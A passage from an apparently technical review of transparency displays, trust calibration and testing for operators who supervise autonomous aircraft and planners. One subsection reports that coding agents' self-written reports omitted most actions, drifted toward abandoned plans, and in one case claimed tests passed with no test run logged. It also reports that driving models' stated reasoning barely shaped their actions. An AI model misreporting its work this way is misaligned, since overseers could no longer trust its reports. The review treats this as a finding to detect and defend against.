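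In the 2023 vehicle experiment, by contrast, the fuller display cut the time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds and lowered workload ratings from 57.6 to 53.0. Gegoff and colleagues credit the use of graphics instead of text, as they do for their 2025 experiment.

That is plausible because a 40-word explanation takes about ten seconds to read, at roughly four words a second, while a glance at a graph takes much less. But the operator first has to learn what the symbols mean. Participants in the 2023 experiment watched a 20-minute training video about the aid before they used it.

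Here too, though, some of the time saved may come from not having to redo the aid's calculations. A display will save time for an operator who would otherwise check the plan by hand, but it will slow down one who would have accepted the plan with one click. The second operator may be the one who most needs to read the display.

### A time budget

At the 2023 decision times, an operator who makes 60 decisions an hour would spend 13.5 minutes on them with the faster display (13.5 seconds per decision) and 18 minutes with the slower one (18.0 seconds per decision). The faster display would leave 4.5 more minutes an hour for other work.

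The difference matters more as the number of plans grows, because plans start to queue. If plans arrive at random and each takes the operator the same time, the average wait before the operator starts on a new plan is:

wait = (u × s) ÷ (2 × (1 − u))

Here s is the time per decision and u is the share of the hour that the operator spends on decisions.

| Plans per hour | Time on decisions, at 13.5 s and 18.0 s each | Average wait, at 13.5 s and 18.0 s each |
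|---|---|---|
| 60 | 13.5 and 18 minutes | 2 and 4 seconds |
| 120 | 27 and 36 minutes | 6 and 14 seconds |
| 180 | 40.5 and 54 minutes | 14 and 81 seconds |

An operator would hardly notice the difference in waiting time at 60 plans an hour, but at 180, each plan waits well over a minute with the slower display, which could be too long for an aircraft approaching bad weather.

These figures come from a laboratory task and can't be used to set staffing levels for a real control room. They are averages for correct decisions only, and the participants had no other aircraft to watch while they decided. A real operator also needs time to switch between aircraft and recall what each was doing. An operator with a long queue would probably hurry, too, and the formula doesn't account for how hurrying affects the quality of decisions.

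### Less time and a second task

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave participants in the vehicle selection task either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. With 12 seconds, participants used the aid's advice less accurately and reported a higher workload.

The fuller display improved overall accuracy and raised trust and usability ratings, but it did not reduce the harm done by time pressure. Suppose, for illustration, that sensitivity (d′) with 25 seconds is 1.6 on the sparse display and 2.0 on the fuller one, and that with 12 seconds it falls to 1.2 and 1.6. Sensitivity is higher on the fuller display at both time limits, but the shorter limit lowers it by 0.4 on both displays. A designer could reasonably keep the fuller display for hurried operators, but couldn't use it to justify giving them less time.

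The 12-second limit is also shorter than the average time for a correct decision in the 2023 experiment, even with the faster display. The tasks aren't identical, but many people given 12 seconds probably had to decide before comparing everything on the screen.

A second task competes for attention in a similar way. In a separate 2023 experiment, Tatasciore's group had people do another task while selecting vehicles, and transparency did not remove the harm caused by the second task either. These two experiments are more relevant to an operator with several aircraft than experiments where people could give each plan their full attention.

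The same doubt arises when the situation changes while the operator is still deciding. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people had to build up evidence over time in a task modelled on spotting hostile ships on a naval radar screen. Automation that directed their attention was useful, but making it more transparent did not improve their performance.

### More than one agent

An operator may also supervise several pieces of software at once. In *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave students two kinds of agent. One recommended uncrewed vehicles for missions, and the other kept a ship on a set path while the student watched for abnormal readings.

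In the first experiment, 12 students handled either one agent at a time or two at once, with the same total number of tasks. Handling two at once raised the average NASA-TLX workload score from 39.8 to 48.3 and lowered self-rated situation awareness from 25.0 to 16.6. Awareness was lowest when the two agents were of different kinds. An operator may therefore find a route planner and a sensor planner harder to follow together than two route planners, even if the amount of work is the same.

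A second experiment, with 22 students, compared a display of the agents' recommendations and warnings with one that also showed their reasoning.

| Average | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | 42.1 | 36.4 |
| Self-rated situation awareness | 17.5 | 22.6 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 82% |

Every measure improved with the fuller display, but students also had less work to do. The display showed the calculations for the vehicle scores, which they otherwise had to do themselves from the formulas. With it, the ship's system also analysed its abnormal readings to help with the diagnosis. The lower workload may come from this help and not from a better understanding of the agents.

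Xu and colleagues recommend transparency as a way to ease the burden of several agents. Their data don't quite test this, because the second experiment did not vary the number of agents. Testing whether transparency reduces the burden of a second agent would require an experiment with one and two agents, each with and without reasoning.

### Where operators look

Most of the evidence on whether transparency displays distract people is workload ratings from single-task experiments. These ratings are weak evidence for an operator with several aircraft, because someone who becomes absorbed in one aircraft's plan and never notices another drifting off course may still honestly report a low workload.

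However, seeing the agent's reasons did not appear to harm the RoboLeader operators' search for targets while they supervised the convoy. Two experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review also tracked people's eyes. In one, people looked longer at a robot's display when it contained more information. The other, in which people judged plans for several uncrewed vehicles, found no difference. Longer looks could mean that people were studying something useful or struggling to understand it, so the first result doesn't show by itself that the display was a distraction.

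More recent eye-tracking evidence comes from pilots of crewed aircraft. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a US Army report from November 2025, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues had 24 Army aviators do four tasks at once on one screen: putting out warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a drifting circle on a target and balancing fuel between tanks. Software estimated the aviators' workload and either suggested automating a task or took it over. In half the sessions, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the software would act.

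| Average | Without panel | With panel |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of looks back at the tracking task | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Rate of looks back at the fuel task | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Tracking score | 79.3 | 79.6 |
| Fuel score | 80.1 | 78.4 |
| NASA-TLX | 61.4 | 61.0 |

The aviators looked back at the tracking and fuel tasks significantly less often when they had the panel. Their scores on those tasks did not change significantly, but the ten-minute sessions may have been too short to include the kind of rare event that an operator misses by looking elsewhere. Their workload ratings did not change significantly either, so the ratings alone would not have revealed the shift in attention.

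Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload and recommend leaving such panels off during demanding phases of flight, but their averages suggest the opposite. When their ten workload measures were tested one by one, only two differed significantly, namely how efficiently the aviators handled several tasks and how well they dealt with the warning lights. According to the table of averages, both were better with the panel. Scores on questions about what would happen next were also higher with it, at about .63 compared with .29, although Vogl and colleagues describe them as lower. Either the table or the interpretation must be wrong, so the report doesn't establish that transparency raises workload.

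The result may also not carry over to a display that explains a flight plan. The panel showed aviators the software's estimate of their workload, which gave them little help with the radio or the fuel. The reason for a proposed diversion, by contrast, concerns the decision the operator is making.

### Alerts lost in a crowded display

An alert is easier to miss among other symbols and colours. The vehicle selection experiments can't show how often this happens, because the messages in their alert window only repeat the hazards on the map. Participants never receive an unrelated warning from another aircraft while they are reading a graph.

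The closest evidence comes from the third nuclear control room experiment, in which the automation carried out whole procedures. Two additional displays showed which step the automation had reached, what it had already done and whether there were any alerts. With these displays, crews detected fewer deviations in the plant and verified less of its information, but their ratings of mental workload did not change.

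Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews could not monitor the plant and the automation at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. In the first two experiments, by contrast, the automation's activity appeared beside the components it controlled, and crews detected more deviations and responded faster. Those experiments also had some separate displays and simpler automation, so the position of the information may explain only part of the difference.

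For the coastal search, this is a reason to draw the proposed detour and predicted ice on the map the operator already watches, instead of in another window. But each added symbol crowds the map. With three aircraft and five symbols for each plan, a low-fuel warning would have to stand out from 15 other marks. To keep warnings easy to see, the designer could show symbols only for the plan that needs a decision, or hide the details until the operator asks for them, and could also reserve one colour and one part of the screen for alerts.

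## Displays that open on request or adapt to the operator

Hiding details until the operator needs them leaves more room for alerts, but the designer must decide what makes the details appear. The operator can open them, or the display can adapt automatically to the plan's risk, the operator's workload or an estimate of the operator's trust. The choices could look like this for the cargo aircraft's proposed diversion to Easton.

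| Details appear | Example | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Every plan comes with its reasons, fuel figures and forecast time | Operators learn to skip information that rarely matters |
| On request | The operator presses "Why Easton?" | An operator who already trusts the plan has no reason to press it |
| When risk is high | The reasons open if the aircraft would land with less than 40 minutes of fuel | An error in the fuel calculation can make a dangerous plan look safe |
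| When workload allows | The reasons close while four other plans are waiting | Operators get the least information when they are most hurried |
| When estimated trust is too high | The forecast time flashes after the operator accepts ten plans without opening the reasons | The ten plans may have been sound, and the operator right to accept them |

### Opening the details on request

In *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents*, Vered, Howe and colleagues (2020) compared a display that operators open on request with "sequential" transparency, in which people step through all the information in a fixed order. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, people with the on-request display asked for detail on 68% of trials. They decided faster than people with the sequential display, trusted the software more, and were similarly accurate.

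Madumal, Singh and colleagues (2018) included an early version of the study in *Interaction Design for Explainable AI*, the proceedings of a workshop they organised. In that version, 36 students used uncrewed vehicles to watch over sites on land and at sea. A software agent recommended two plans, and the students chose the better one or said that neither was suitable. Tabs contained what the agent had perceived, what it inferred from that, and what it predicted.

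Students with the on-request display were right 55% of the time, compared with 51% for the sequential display, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .31). Their response times were about 15% shorter, and they rated their trust at 4.04, compared with 3.66. The usability ratings were almost the same (2.23 and 2.13, p = .25), although the paper describes the on-request display as much easier to use.

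The sequential display is a weak baseline. People who have to step through every tab will take longer than people who can skip some, even if both groups think equally hard about the plan. Most transparency displays show all the information at once, but no group used a display like that. The result is therefore better evidence against forcing operators through a fixed sequence than for hiding information until they ask. Accuracy was also low with both displays, considering that guessing among three answers would be right a third of the time.

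The same proceedings describe a more elaborate design for Allied IMPACT, a control system in which one operator supervises more than a dozen autonomous vehicles. The software records where each piece of information came from and what it affected. When an updated intelligence report changes what an aircraft should do, the software notifies the operator that an explanation is available. A virtual presenter can then describe the chain of events, with the places involved marked on a map. The design also uses a record of operators' earlier interactions to shorten explanations for those who already know the situation. The paper shows that software can generate such explanations but doesn't test whether operators open them or make better decisions with them.

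### Who opens the details, and when

Tatasciore and colleagues made a more direct comparison in the two newer experiments from their pooled analysis. Students did the vehicle selection task with the sparse display, with the fuller one, and with a choice between the two. The aid was right 80% of the time in both experiments.

In the first, students looked at each mission for six seconds before the aid made its recommendation. They rated how difficult the mission seemed and then, in the on-request block, chose a display. In the second, they saw the recommendation immediately on the sparse display and could open the fuller one at any time with a click.

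| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Missions on which students chose the fuller display | 39% | 43% |
| Students who never chose it | 12 of 73 | 21 of 88 |
| Students who always chose it | 4 of 73 | 12 of 88 |

These rates are low for a display that opened without delay and added little clutter. The researchers designed it that way because students in a pilot study were already reluctant to choose the fuller display. The researchers suggest that people avoid it because it gives them more to process. In service, a slow radio link or a crowded map could discourage operators further.

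Students in the first experiment opened the fuller display more often on missions they found difficult. On average, they rated the difficulty of missions on which they opened it at 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for missions on which they kept the sparse display. They opened it on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, which was not a significant difference.

Difficulty is a reasonable guide to when a person needs help but a poor one to when the aid is wrong, because an aid can overlook a storm on a mission that looks easy. If students' requests in the second experiment were unrelated to the aid's errors, they would have had the fuller display open for only about 9 of every 20 wrong plans. In the first experiment, students couldn't have reacted to anything suspicious in the plan, because they chose the display before seeing the plan.

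Letting students choose the display did not improve their accuracy in either experiment, although Tatasciore and colleagues had expected people to study information more thoroughly if they had asked for it. Students with a choice accepted more sound plans than they did with the sparse display, but neither sensitivity (d′) nor the correct rejection rate differed significantly between the three conditions. In the first experiment, students rated their workload higher in the block where they chose, perhaps because choosing added a task. Workload did not differ significantly in the second experiment, which measured it after every mission.

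These experiments can't show whether students asked for the fuller display too rarely. Students opened it on the missions they found hard, where they would probably have made more mistakes anyway, so comparing missions with and without it would be misleading. The fuller display had also brought little benefit when it was always shown, so an on-request version had little benefit to preserve. The researchers suggest showing people an estimate of each mission's difficulty to help them decide when to ask. For calibrating trust, an estimate of how likely the aid is to be wrong would be more useful.

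### Detecting overtrust from the operator's choices

An adaptive display doesn't depend on the operator to ask, but it needs some sign of when to intervene. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, use the operator's own choices. Their method applies to tasks that a person can either hand to the automation or do by hand, and it works as follows:

1. The software estimates how likely the automation is to succeed and how likely the person is to succeed by hand.
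2. It records which of the two the person chooses. Choosing the automation implies that the person expects it to do better than they would.
3. If the person chooses the automation when working by hand would be more reliable, the software marks that choice as overtrust.
4. If it marks the current choice and at least one of the previous two, it shows a cue to make the person reconsider.

Suppose that in a storm the automation is right 50% of the time and a person working by hand is right 75% of the time, so choosing the automation is a mistake. Someone who chooses automation, hand, automation gets a cue after the third choice. Someone who chooses automation, hand, hand, automation gets no cue, because neither of the two choices before the last was a mistake. Undertrust is the reverse case, working by hand when the automation would do better. Okamura and Yamada defined undertrust but tested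 only overtrust.

In an online experiment, people flew a simulated drone along a road and checked for potholes at a series of checkpoints, using either the drone's automatic inspection or manual inspection, in which they studied the picture themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time until the sixth checkpoint, when a thunderstorm began and the drone's reliability dropped to 50%. The screen always showed the current reliability, and people knew that manual inspection was right about 75% of the time on average.

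Four groups got different cues just after they pressed the button for automatic inspection, and a fifth got none. The figures for the storm cover the six checkpoints where cues could appear.

| Cue | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Accuracy in storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
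| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Without a cue, people barely changed their behaviour, even though they could hear the thunder and see the reliability indicator fall. In the icing experiment, by contrast, pilots made good use of a continually updated confidence display. All four groups with cues switched to manual inspection significantly more often in the storm than in good weather. The written message, "This choice might not be a good idea", had the largest effect and was the only cue that referred to the choice the person had just made.

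The group with the written message also detected potholes with significantly better sensitivity than the group without a cue (d′ of 0.92 compared with 0.38). Here, d′ measures how well the person and the drone together distinguished damaged road from undamaged road, not how well people distinguished good automatic results from bad ones. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

The improvement is about what one would expect if people had only inspected by hand more often. People were right about 88% of the time when they inspected by hand at these checkpoints. The group with a cue did so 63% of the time and otherwise used an inspection that was right half the time, so it should have been right about 74% of the time, close to the 72% observed. The same calculation gives 58% for the group without a cue, which reached 60%.

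The experiment also doesn't show whether the cue has to adapt to the person, because it had no group that got the written message when the storm began regardless of their choices. If a message given to everyone worked equally well, the software wouldn't need to monitor anyone's trust. The results exclude 78 of the 194 people who started, because they flew too far off the route to finish in time. The remaining 116 may have been unusually attentive or skilled.

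Applying the method to a real aircraft is harder because the software must detect when it has become less reliable than the operator. In the experiment, the experimenters had set the reliability themselves. If an outdated forecast caused the planning software to overestimate its own reliability, the method would treat the operator's acceptance as well-calibrated trust.

An adaptive display could also mistake a sensible choice for overtrust. An operator with three aircraft may hand over a task to save time, knowing they could do it better by hand. Okamura and Yamada suggest multiplying the person's chance of success by a factor that reflects how much they want to do the task themselves. With a factor of 0.6, a 75% chance by hand would count as 45%, and using an automatic inspection that is right 50% of the time would no longer produce a cue. The designer would have to find the right factor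 by experiment, and it would change with the operator's workload.

### Telling people that their trust is wrong

A general reminder to be careful seems to do less. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), another experiment with uncrewed vehicles from the University of Western Australia, gave some participants feedback when their trust was inappropriate, telling them to take their time and check the information on the display carefully. The feedback did not make their use of the automation more accurate or increase the benefit of a more transparent display. The more transparent display itself improved accuracy, decision time, workload, trust and usability.

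The results may differ from those of the pothole experiment because people there could act on the warning directly. When they read that automatic inspection might not be a good idea, they could press the other button and would usually get a better result, whereas people told to check the display carefully still had to find the mistake. But the two experiments differed in many other ways, including how often the automation was wrong.

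A cue also has no effect if the person would have made the same choice without it. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes Pred-RC, a method that predicts how likely someone is to rely on the machine with and without confidence information, then compares the two predictions to decide whether to show that information. Such a method could keep unnecessary cues off a crowded screen if its predictions are accurate.

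### Controlling trust and workload together

*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) adjusts the amount of information instead of adding a warning. It uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical method for choosing actions when the state being controlled is hidden. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken.

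Participants searched 15 buildings per mission with help from a simulated robot. The robot surveyed each building for gunmen and recommended light or heavy armour, and was right 70% of the time. Searching took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour. Participants who were wearing light armour when they met gunmen lost another 20 seconds to injury. The low-transparency display showed the robot's finding and recommendation, the medium one added a bar showing the level of danger the robot had sensed, and the high one added seven thermal images from inside the building.

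| Part of the model | In this experiment |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | Trust (low or high) and workload (low or high) |
| Actions | The robot's recommendation, whether its previous one was right, and the transparency level |
| Observations | Whether the person agrees, and how long they take to respond |
| Reward | Minus the seconds lost through the decision, combined with minus the response time |

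The controller can choose only the transparency level. The other two parts of the "action" are circumstances that affect the person's trust and workload.

After each decision, the controller updates its estimate of the hidden states, which is called its belief. For trust, the calculation is:

new belief in high trust = (H × h) ÷ (H × h + L × l)

H and L are the predicted probabilities, before the person responds, that their trust is high or low. Lowercase h and l are the probabilities that a person with high or low trust would give the observed response.

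Suppose the controller puts the chance of high trust at 87%, which is also what the researchers estimated for people at the start. The robot's previous recommendation was wrong, and the display is at the medium level. For illustration, assume that in these circumstances a person with high trust has an 80% chance of keeping it, and a person with low trust has a 40% chance of moving to high. The predicted chance of high trust is then:

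H = 0.87 × 0.80 + 0.13 × 0.40 = 0.748

L is therefore 0.252. Now the person disagrees with the robot. In the researchers' fitted model, people with high trust disagree about 2.1% of the time and people with low trust about 99.7% of the time. The new belief in high trust is:

(0.748 × 0.021) ÷ (0.748 × 0.021 + 0.252 × 0.997) = 0.06

A single disagreement reduced the estimate from 75% to 6%, while agreement would have raised it to 99.9%. The controller estimates workload from response times in the same way. A response in less than about 1.2 seconds makes low workload more likely, and a slower one makes high workload more likely.

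The controller then calculates the expected long-run reward of each transparency level for every combination of trust and workload. It averages these values, weighting each by the current estimated probability of that combination, and picks the level with the highest average. A designer can set the weight of good decisions relative to fast ones. With equal weights, the controller never used the thermal images, because they took too long to study. It did use them when decisions had more than 90% of the weight and the estimated probability that the person's trust was high was close to 1.

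High trust could be a problem with these rewards. When the robot recommended light armour, it was right 70% of the time, so agreeing took 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average, while disagreeing and wearing heavy armour took 7. Someone with no other information should therefore have rejected every recommendation of light armour. When the robot recommended heavy armour, agreeing took 7 seconds and disagreeing took 17 on average, so the controller tried to keep trust high.

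### What the controller achieved

Akash and colleagues fitted the model to data from 196 people and tested the controller on another 197. Always showing the thermal images led to the best decisions, while the low and medium displays led to faster responses. The controller's results fell between those of the low and high displays on both measures. With 91% of the weight on decisions, for example, it led to better decisions but slower responses than the medium display.

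The controller let designers trade speed against accuracy, but it did not produce better decisions than a display that always showed everything. It may still be useful where operators can't study images for every plan. The experiment did not include a display that switched levels at random as often as the controller did, which would probably also fall between the extremes in speed and accuracy. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much the estimates of trust and workload contributed.

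The model's definition of trust is also a problem for calibration. Agreement and high trust almost always go together in the model, so "high trust" means little more than "agreed with the last recommendation". An operator who spots the robot's mistake in the images and rejects its advice is well calibrated, but the controller records low trust. In the model, a person is also equally likely to agree whether the current recommendation is right or wrong. The controller can therefore plan to make people more or less ready to agree, but its calculations leave out the main benefit of the thermal images, which is helping people tell good advice from bad.

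Akash and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. They modelled trust and workload as independent, although a tired or overloaded person may trust a machine differently. They also fitted the model to missions with a fixed display, so it omits any effect of the display changing from one building to the next. Such changes could confuse an operator. If the forecast time appears beside some plans and not others, its absence could mean that the forecast is recent or only that the controller has estimated that the operator is busy.

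In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, 2018), a robot infers a person's trust from their behavior. To maximize the team's long-term reward, it chooses actions partly to reveal or change that trust. Whether this improves calibration depends on the reward, because a system penalized for every interruption could score well by persuading people not to interrupt.

### Estimating trust when errors are rare

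Both kinds of display work least well for overtrusting operators, the people they are most meant to help. These operators have no reason to open the details, since the plan already looks right. If they never open the forecast, for example, they won't learn that some forecasts are old. Okamura and Yamada describe this as a trap: people need new evidence to change their trust, but they won't encounter it until they change what they do.

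More reliable autonomy should make requests even rarer, because each check then has less expected value. Tatasciore and colleagues expect people to ask for detail more often when automation is less reliable. The 21 students who never opened the fuller display had an aid that was wrong on one mission in five, and they learned of its mistakes after every mission. By the same reasoning, operators of a planner that is wrong once in 10,000 plans would have even less reason to ask.

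Automatic trust estimation is also difficult because careful and careless operators both accept most sound plans, which makes them hard to tell apart. Their responses to wrong plans would differ clearly, but an operator may go many months without seeing one. The software would also need information showing that the plan was wrong. The armour controller received this information after every building, but a planner in service may never receive evidence that a diversion was unnecessary.

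In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) predict a supervisor's trust from the system's performance, using few questionnaires. They collected data from 51 people who supervised simulated robots searching for survivors. Their model uses different equations for good and poor performance because people can lose trust quickly and gain it slowly. It can also group people with similar trust patterns, so it needs less data about each new supervisor.

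Suppose a supervisor's trust falls by 10 points after a failure and rises by 2 after a success. If one task in six fails, trust will stay roughly level. If one in 10,000 fails, trust will be at its maximum almost all the time. The model may describe such a supervisor correctly, but an estimate that rarely leaves its maximum can't be used to decide which plans the display should explain more fully.

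Software can record signs other than acceptance that may help, such as whether the operator opened the reasons, how long they looked and whether they consulted another weather source. These signs are ambiguous too, since a long look can mean careful study or confusion. In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) propose using estimates of the operator's state to decide what the software explains and when. Possible measures of that state include behaviour and brain activity. Their review covers 100 studies of autonomous ships, whose operators supervise from shore and may have to take over. Adapting the explanations in this way is meant to reduce mental load and help operators take control in time.

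The proposal describes a design but gives no evidence that it works. The design seems most promising for handovers and emergencies, because the review finds unsafe human actions concentrated there and too much information could delay the operator. Measuring brain activity might show that an operator is overloaded, but it would not show that a plan relies on an outdated forecast.

A designer can avoid much of this difficulty by having the details open in response to evidence about the plan, such as a newer weather report that contradicts the planner's forecast, rather than in response to an estimate of the operator's trust. Operators who would never have pressed "Why Easton?" would then see the details. The details won't open if the newer report never arrives, so the time of the forecast should stay on the screen even when the other details are closed.

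## Testing the display before and after it enters service

Developers should check that the display is accurate before they test operators with it. Suppose the display gives crosswind as the reason for the diversion to Easton, but the planner chose Easton to save fuel. An operator who carefully compares the crosswind with the latest report would be checking the wrong thing.

### Checking the display against the planner

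The check needs a log of what the planner did and a way to run it again with different inputs. It can go as follows:

1. For a sample of plans, record every input the planner used, the time each input arrived, the decision, and everything the display showed.
2. Compare the display with the log. If the display takes its wind figure from a newer report than the planner does, it could show a 12-knot crosswind beside a plan based on 26 knots.
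3. Change an input that the display gives as a reason, and run the planner again. If the crosswind drops to 12 knots, the planner should stop recommending the diversion, and the crosswind warning should disappear.
4. Change an input that the display does not mention. If the plan changes, the display is leaving out a cause.

This is simplest for a planner that adds up weighted scores, because developers can read each term and work out exactly what a change should do. In the earlier comparison of airports, Easton had a total of 74 and scored 20 for cargo handling, which had a weight of 10%. Raising that score to 50 should raise the total to 77. If the screen shows any other total, either the planner or the display has a fault.

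A display can mislead even when all its scores are right. If the planner rules out Weston because its runway is closed and then scores the remaining airports, a table of scores would omit the rule that excluded Weston.

A learned model, such as a neural network, has no such terms to read, so developers often use a separate method to produce an explanation after the model has decided. They can test the explanation by treating it as a prediction. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a measure called infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced:

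infidelity = average of (change the explanation predicts − change observed)²

Suppose the model gives Easton 90 points, and the explanation attributes 30 of them to the crosswind. Removing the crosswind should lower the score by about 30. If the score falls by 28, the squared error is 4. If it falls by only 5, the squared error is 625, and the crosswind was not the main reason for the score. The changes have to be realistic, because a model may respond strangely to unrealistic conditions, such as a calm airport in the middle of a storm.

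The test also needs a control. *D'BEAST* (2026) explains a driving agent's choices by pointing to bad experiences in its training. To test an explanation, the researchers remove those experiences and see whether the choice changes. They then remove the same number of unrelated bad experiences, which should not change the choice. Without the second step, a model whose choices change after any disturbance would seem to confirm every explanation.

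Research on self-driving cars shows that a fluent explanation may not reflect how a vehicle chooses its path. Some driving models write out their reasoning before they produce a path for the car. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) replaced that reasoning in two models with text that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration, all for the same scene. Both models produced nearly the same path each time, as long as they had the camera images or the car's recent motion. If a display showed this reasoning, the operator would be reading text that had almost no influence on where the vehicle went.

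Developers can also test whether an explanation helps people predict what the software will do, as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes for language models. An observer sees a decision with or without its explanation, then predicts what the model would do in a slightly different case. For the diversion, observers could predict whether the planner would still choose Easton if the crosswind were 18 knots. If the explanation does not improve their predictions, it has not helped them understand how the planner works.

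None of these tests is conclusive. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) notes that different tests capture different aspects of faithfulness, and that passing one does not establish faithfulness. A faithful explanation can also accompany a wrong plan, such as a diversion based on the 11:00 forecast.

### Software that writes its own report

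Some autonomous software now writes a summary of its own work. The best figures on how much of the work these summaries cover come from programming. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the final reports of coding agents, which edit files and run commands for a developer, with automatic logs of their actions in 5,115 working sessions.

On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions. Much of the omission is unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, and readers would not want a list of every file the agent opened. But reports mentioned about the same share of actions whether or not the developer later had to correct the work, so a reader could not use a report's completeness to judge whether the work had gone well.

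The further an agent departed from its original plan, the more its report also resembled that plan rather than the log. When an agent followed its plan, its report resembled the log. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although its log contained no test run.

The study does not establish how often such claims were false. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to judge whether the log supported each claim, but it agreed poorly with their own judgements and accepted too many of the agents' claims, so they drew no conclusions from it. They also studied only coding agents, so the 9.4% is not an estimate for aircraft. An aircraft's reports could plausibly drift towards the plan too. For example, a search aircraft that skipped part of its area to avoid cloud might report "Northern sector searched as planned". Developers can catch this by comparing each claim with the recorded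 track, and can have the display show the track beside the summary.

### Inserting wrong plans

Once the display accurately represents the planner, the developers can test whether it helps operators. They need to insert wrong plans, because the planner may produce too few on its own. They also need to include sound plans that a suspicious operator might reject.

| Inserted plan | Example | Right response | Likely problem if the operator errs |
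|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and the display reveals it | The planner used the 11:00 forecast, and the display also lists the 13:50 report | Reject | Did not read or understand the display |
| Wrong, and only another source reveals it | Easton has just closed, according to the airport's notices | Reject | Relied on the display and stopped checking elsewhere |
| Sound despite an error | The planner used a crosswind of 26 knots, the true figure is 23, and the limit is 20 | Accept | Rejects any plan with a mistake in it |
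| Sound but surprising | The planner passes over a nearer airport whose runway is too short | Accept | Rejects unfamiliar plans |

Errors that the display does not reveal are the easiest to leave out of a test and may matter most. Suppose operators with the old display catch 50% of wrong plans, whether or not the new display would reveal the error. With the new display, they catch 80% of the errors it reveals but only 30% of the others, because they have stopped looking at other sources. A test that used only errors the new display reveals would show a gain of 30 percentage points. But if the display does not reveal 70% of the planner's real errors, operators in service would catch 45% of wrong plans, fewer than with the old display.

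The developers should therefore take the inserted errors from the planner's own failures where they can, in roughly the proportions in which those failures occur. Before the test, experts with plenty of time should agree on the right response to each plan. Each wrong plan should be paired with a correct one that differs only in the fact that makes the first plan wrong, so that operators cannot learn, for example, that every diversion to Easton is wrong. Half the operators should see a given plan on the old display and half on the new one.

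In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) inserted a different kind of error, a misleading confidence figure. They had 14 military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience sit in an F-16 simulator and direct four uncrewed aircraft against air defences. For each of five radar signals, a tablet showed the percentage confidence, based on the aircraft's combined sensor readings, that the signal came from a real target and not a decoy. Participants were to treat a figure above 80% as a recommendation to attack. About half the figures were misleading, but participants could check them against each aircraft's own sensor readings.

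Participants rated their trust at 3.82 out of 5 on missions where the figures were good throughout or at the start, and at 2.37 on the others. They also followed more recommendations and identified more signals correctly in the first group. Trust did not change significantly when accuracy changed partway through a mission, so Scielzo and Lin conclude that early accuracy anchors trust. If so, a failure in the first few minutes of a test would give a different result from the same failure at the end, and testers should vary when the failure occurs.

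That conclusion needs confirming, because the paper's text and its design table differ on which recommendations were misleading in two of the four missions. The analysis covers whether participants followed the recommendations but not how often they opened the sensor readings, so it cannot show whether those who spared the decoys had checked them or had simply stopped believing the figures.

### How many operators a test needs

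In service, an operator may meet one wrong plan in months. A realistic test would therefore give each operator one failure at most, but then each operator supplies only one answer, caught or missed. To compare two displays, the testers need roughly this many operators for each:

operators per display = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the correct rejection rates with the two displays. The constant 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at a two-sided 5% significance level. Distinguishing a rate of 65% from one of 75% requires 326 operators per display by this formula, or about 330 by a more exact version. That makes about 660 people in total, more than many drone programmes employ. With 20 operators per display, the test could reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 40% against 80%.

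Testing each operator on more failures reduces the number of operators needed, but less than proportionally, because a careless operator tends to be careless every time. The required number is multiplied by [1 + (m − 1)r] ÷ m, where m is the number of failures each operator meets and r is the correlation between one operator's responses to different failures. The table assumes that r is 0.2, that one plan in 100 is wrong, and that an operator handles 60 plans an hour.

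| Failures per operator | Operators per display | Plans per operator | Hours per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 330 | 100 | 1.7 |
| 5 | about 120 | 500 | 8 |
| 10 | about 90 | 1,000 | 17 |
| 20 | about 80 | 2,000 | 33 |

Extra hours of testing add very little once each operator has met ten failures. The test needs at least 66 operators per display, however many failures each one meets.

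Having each operator use both displays reduces the number of operators needed far more. With ten failures on each display, about 27 operators in total would be enough, provided the new display helps everyone to a similar degree. But each operator would see 20 failures. To fit them into a day or two, the testers would have to make wrong plans much more common than in service, and operators who have just seen several wrong plans will watch for the next one.

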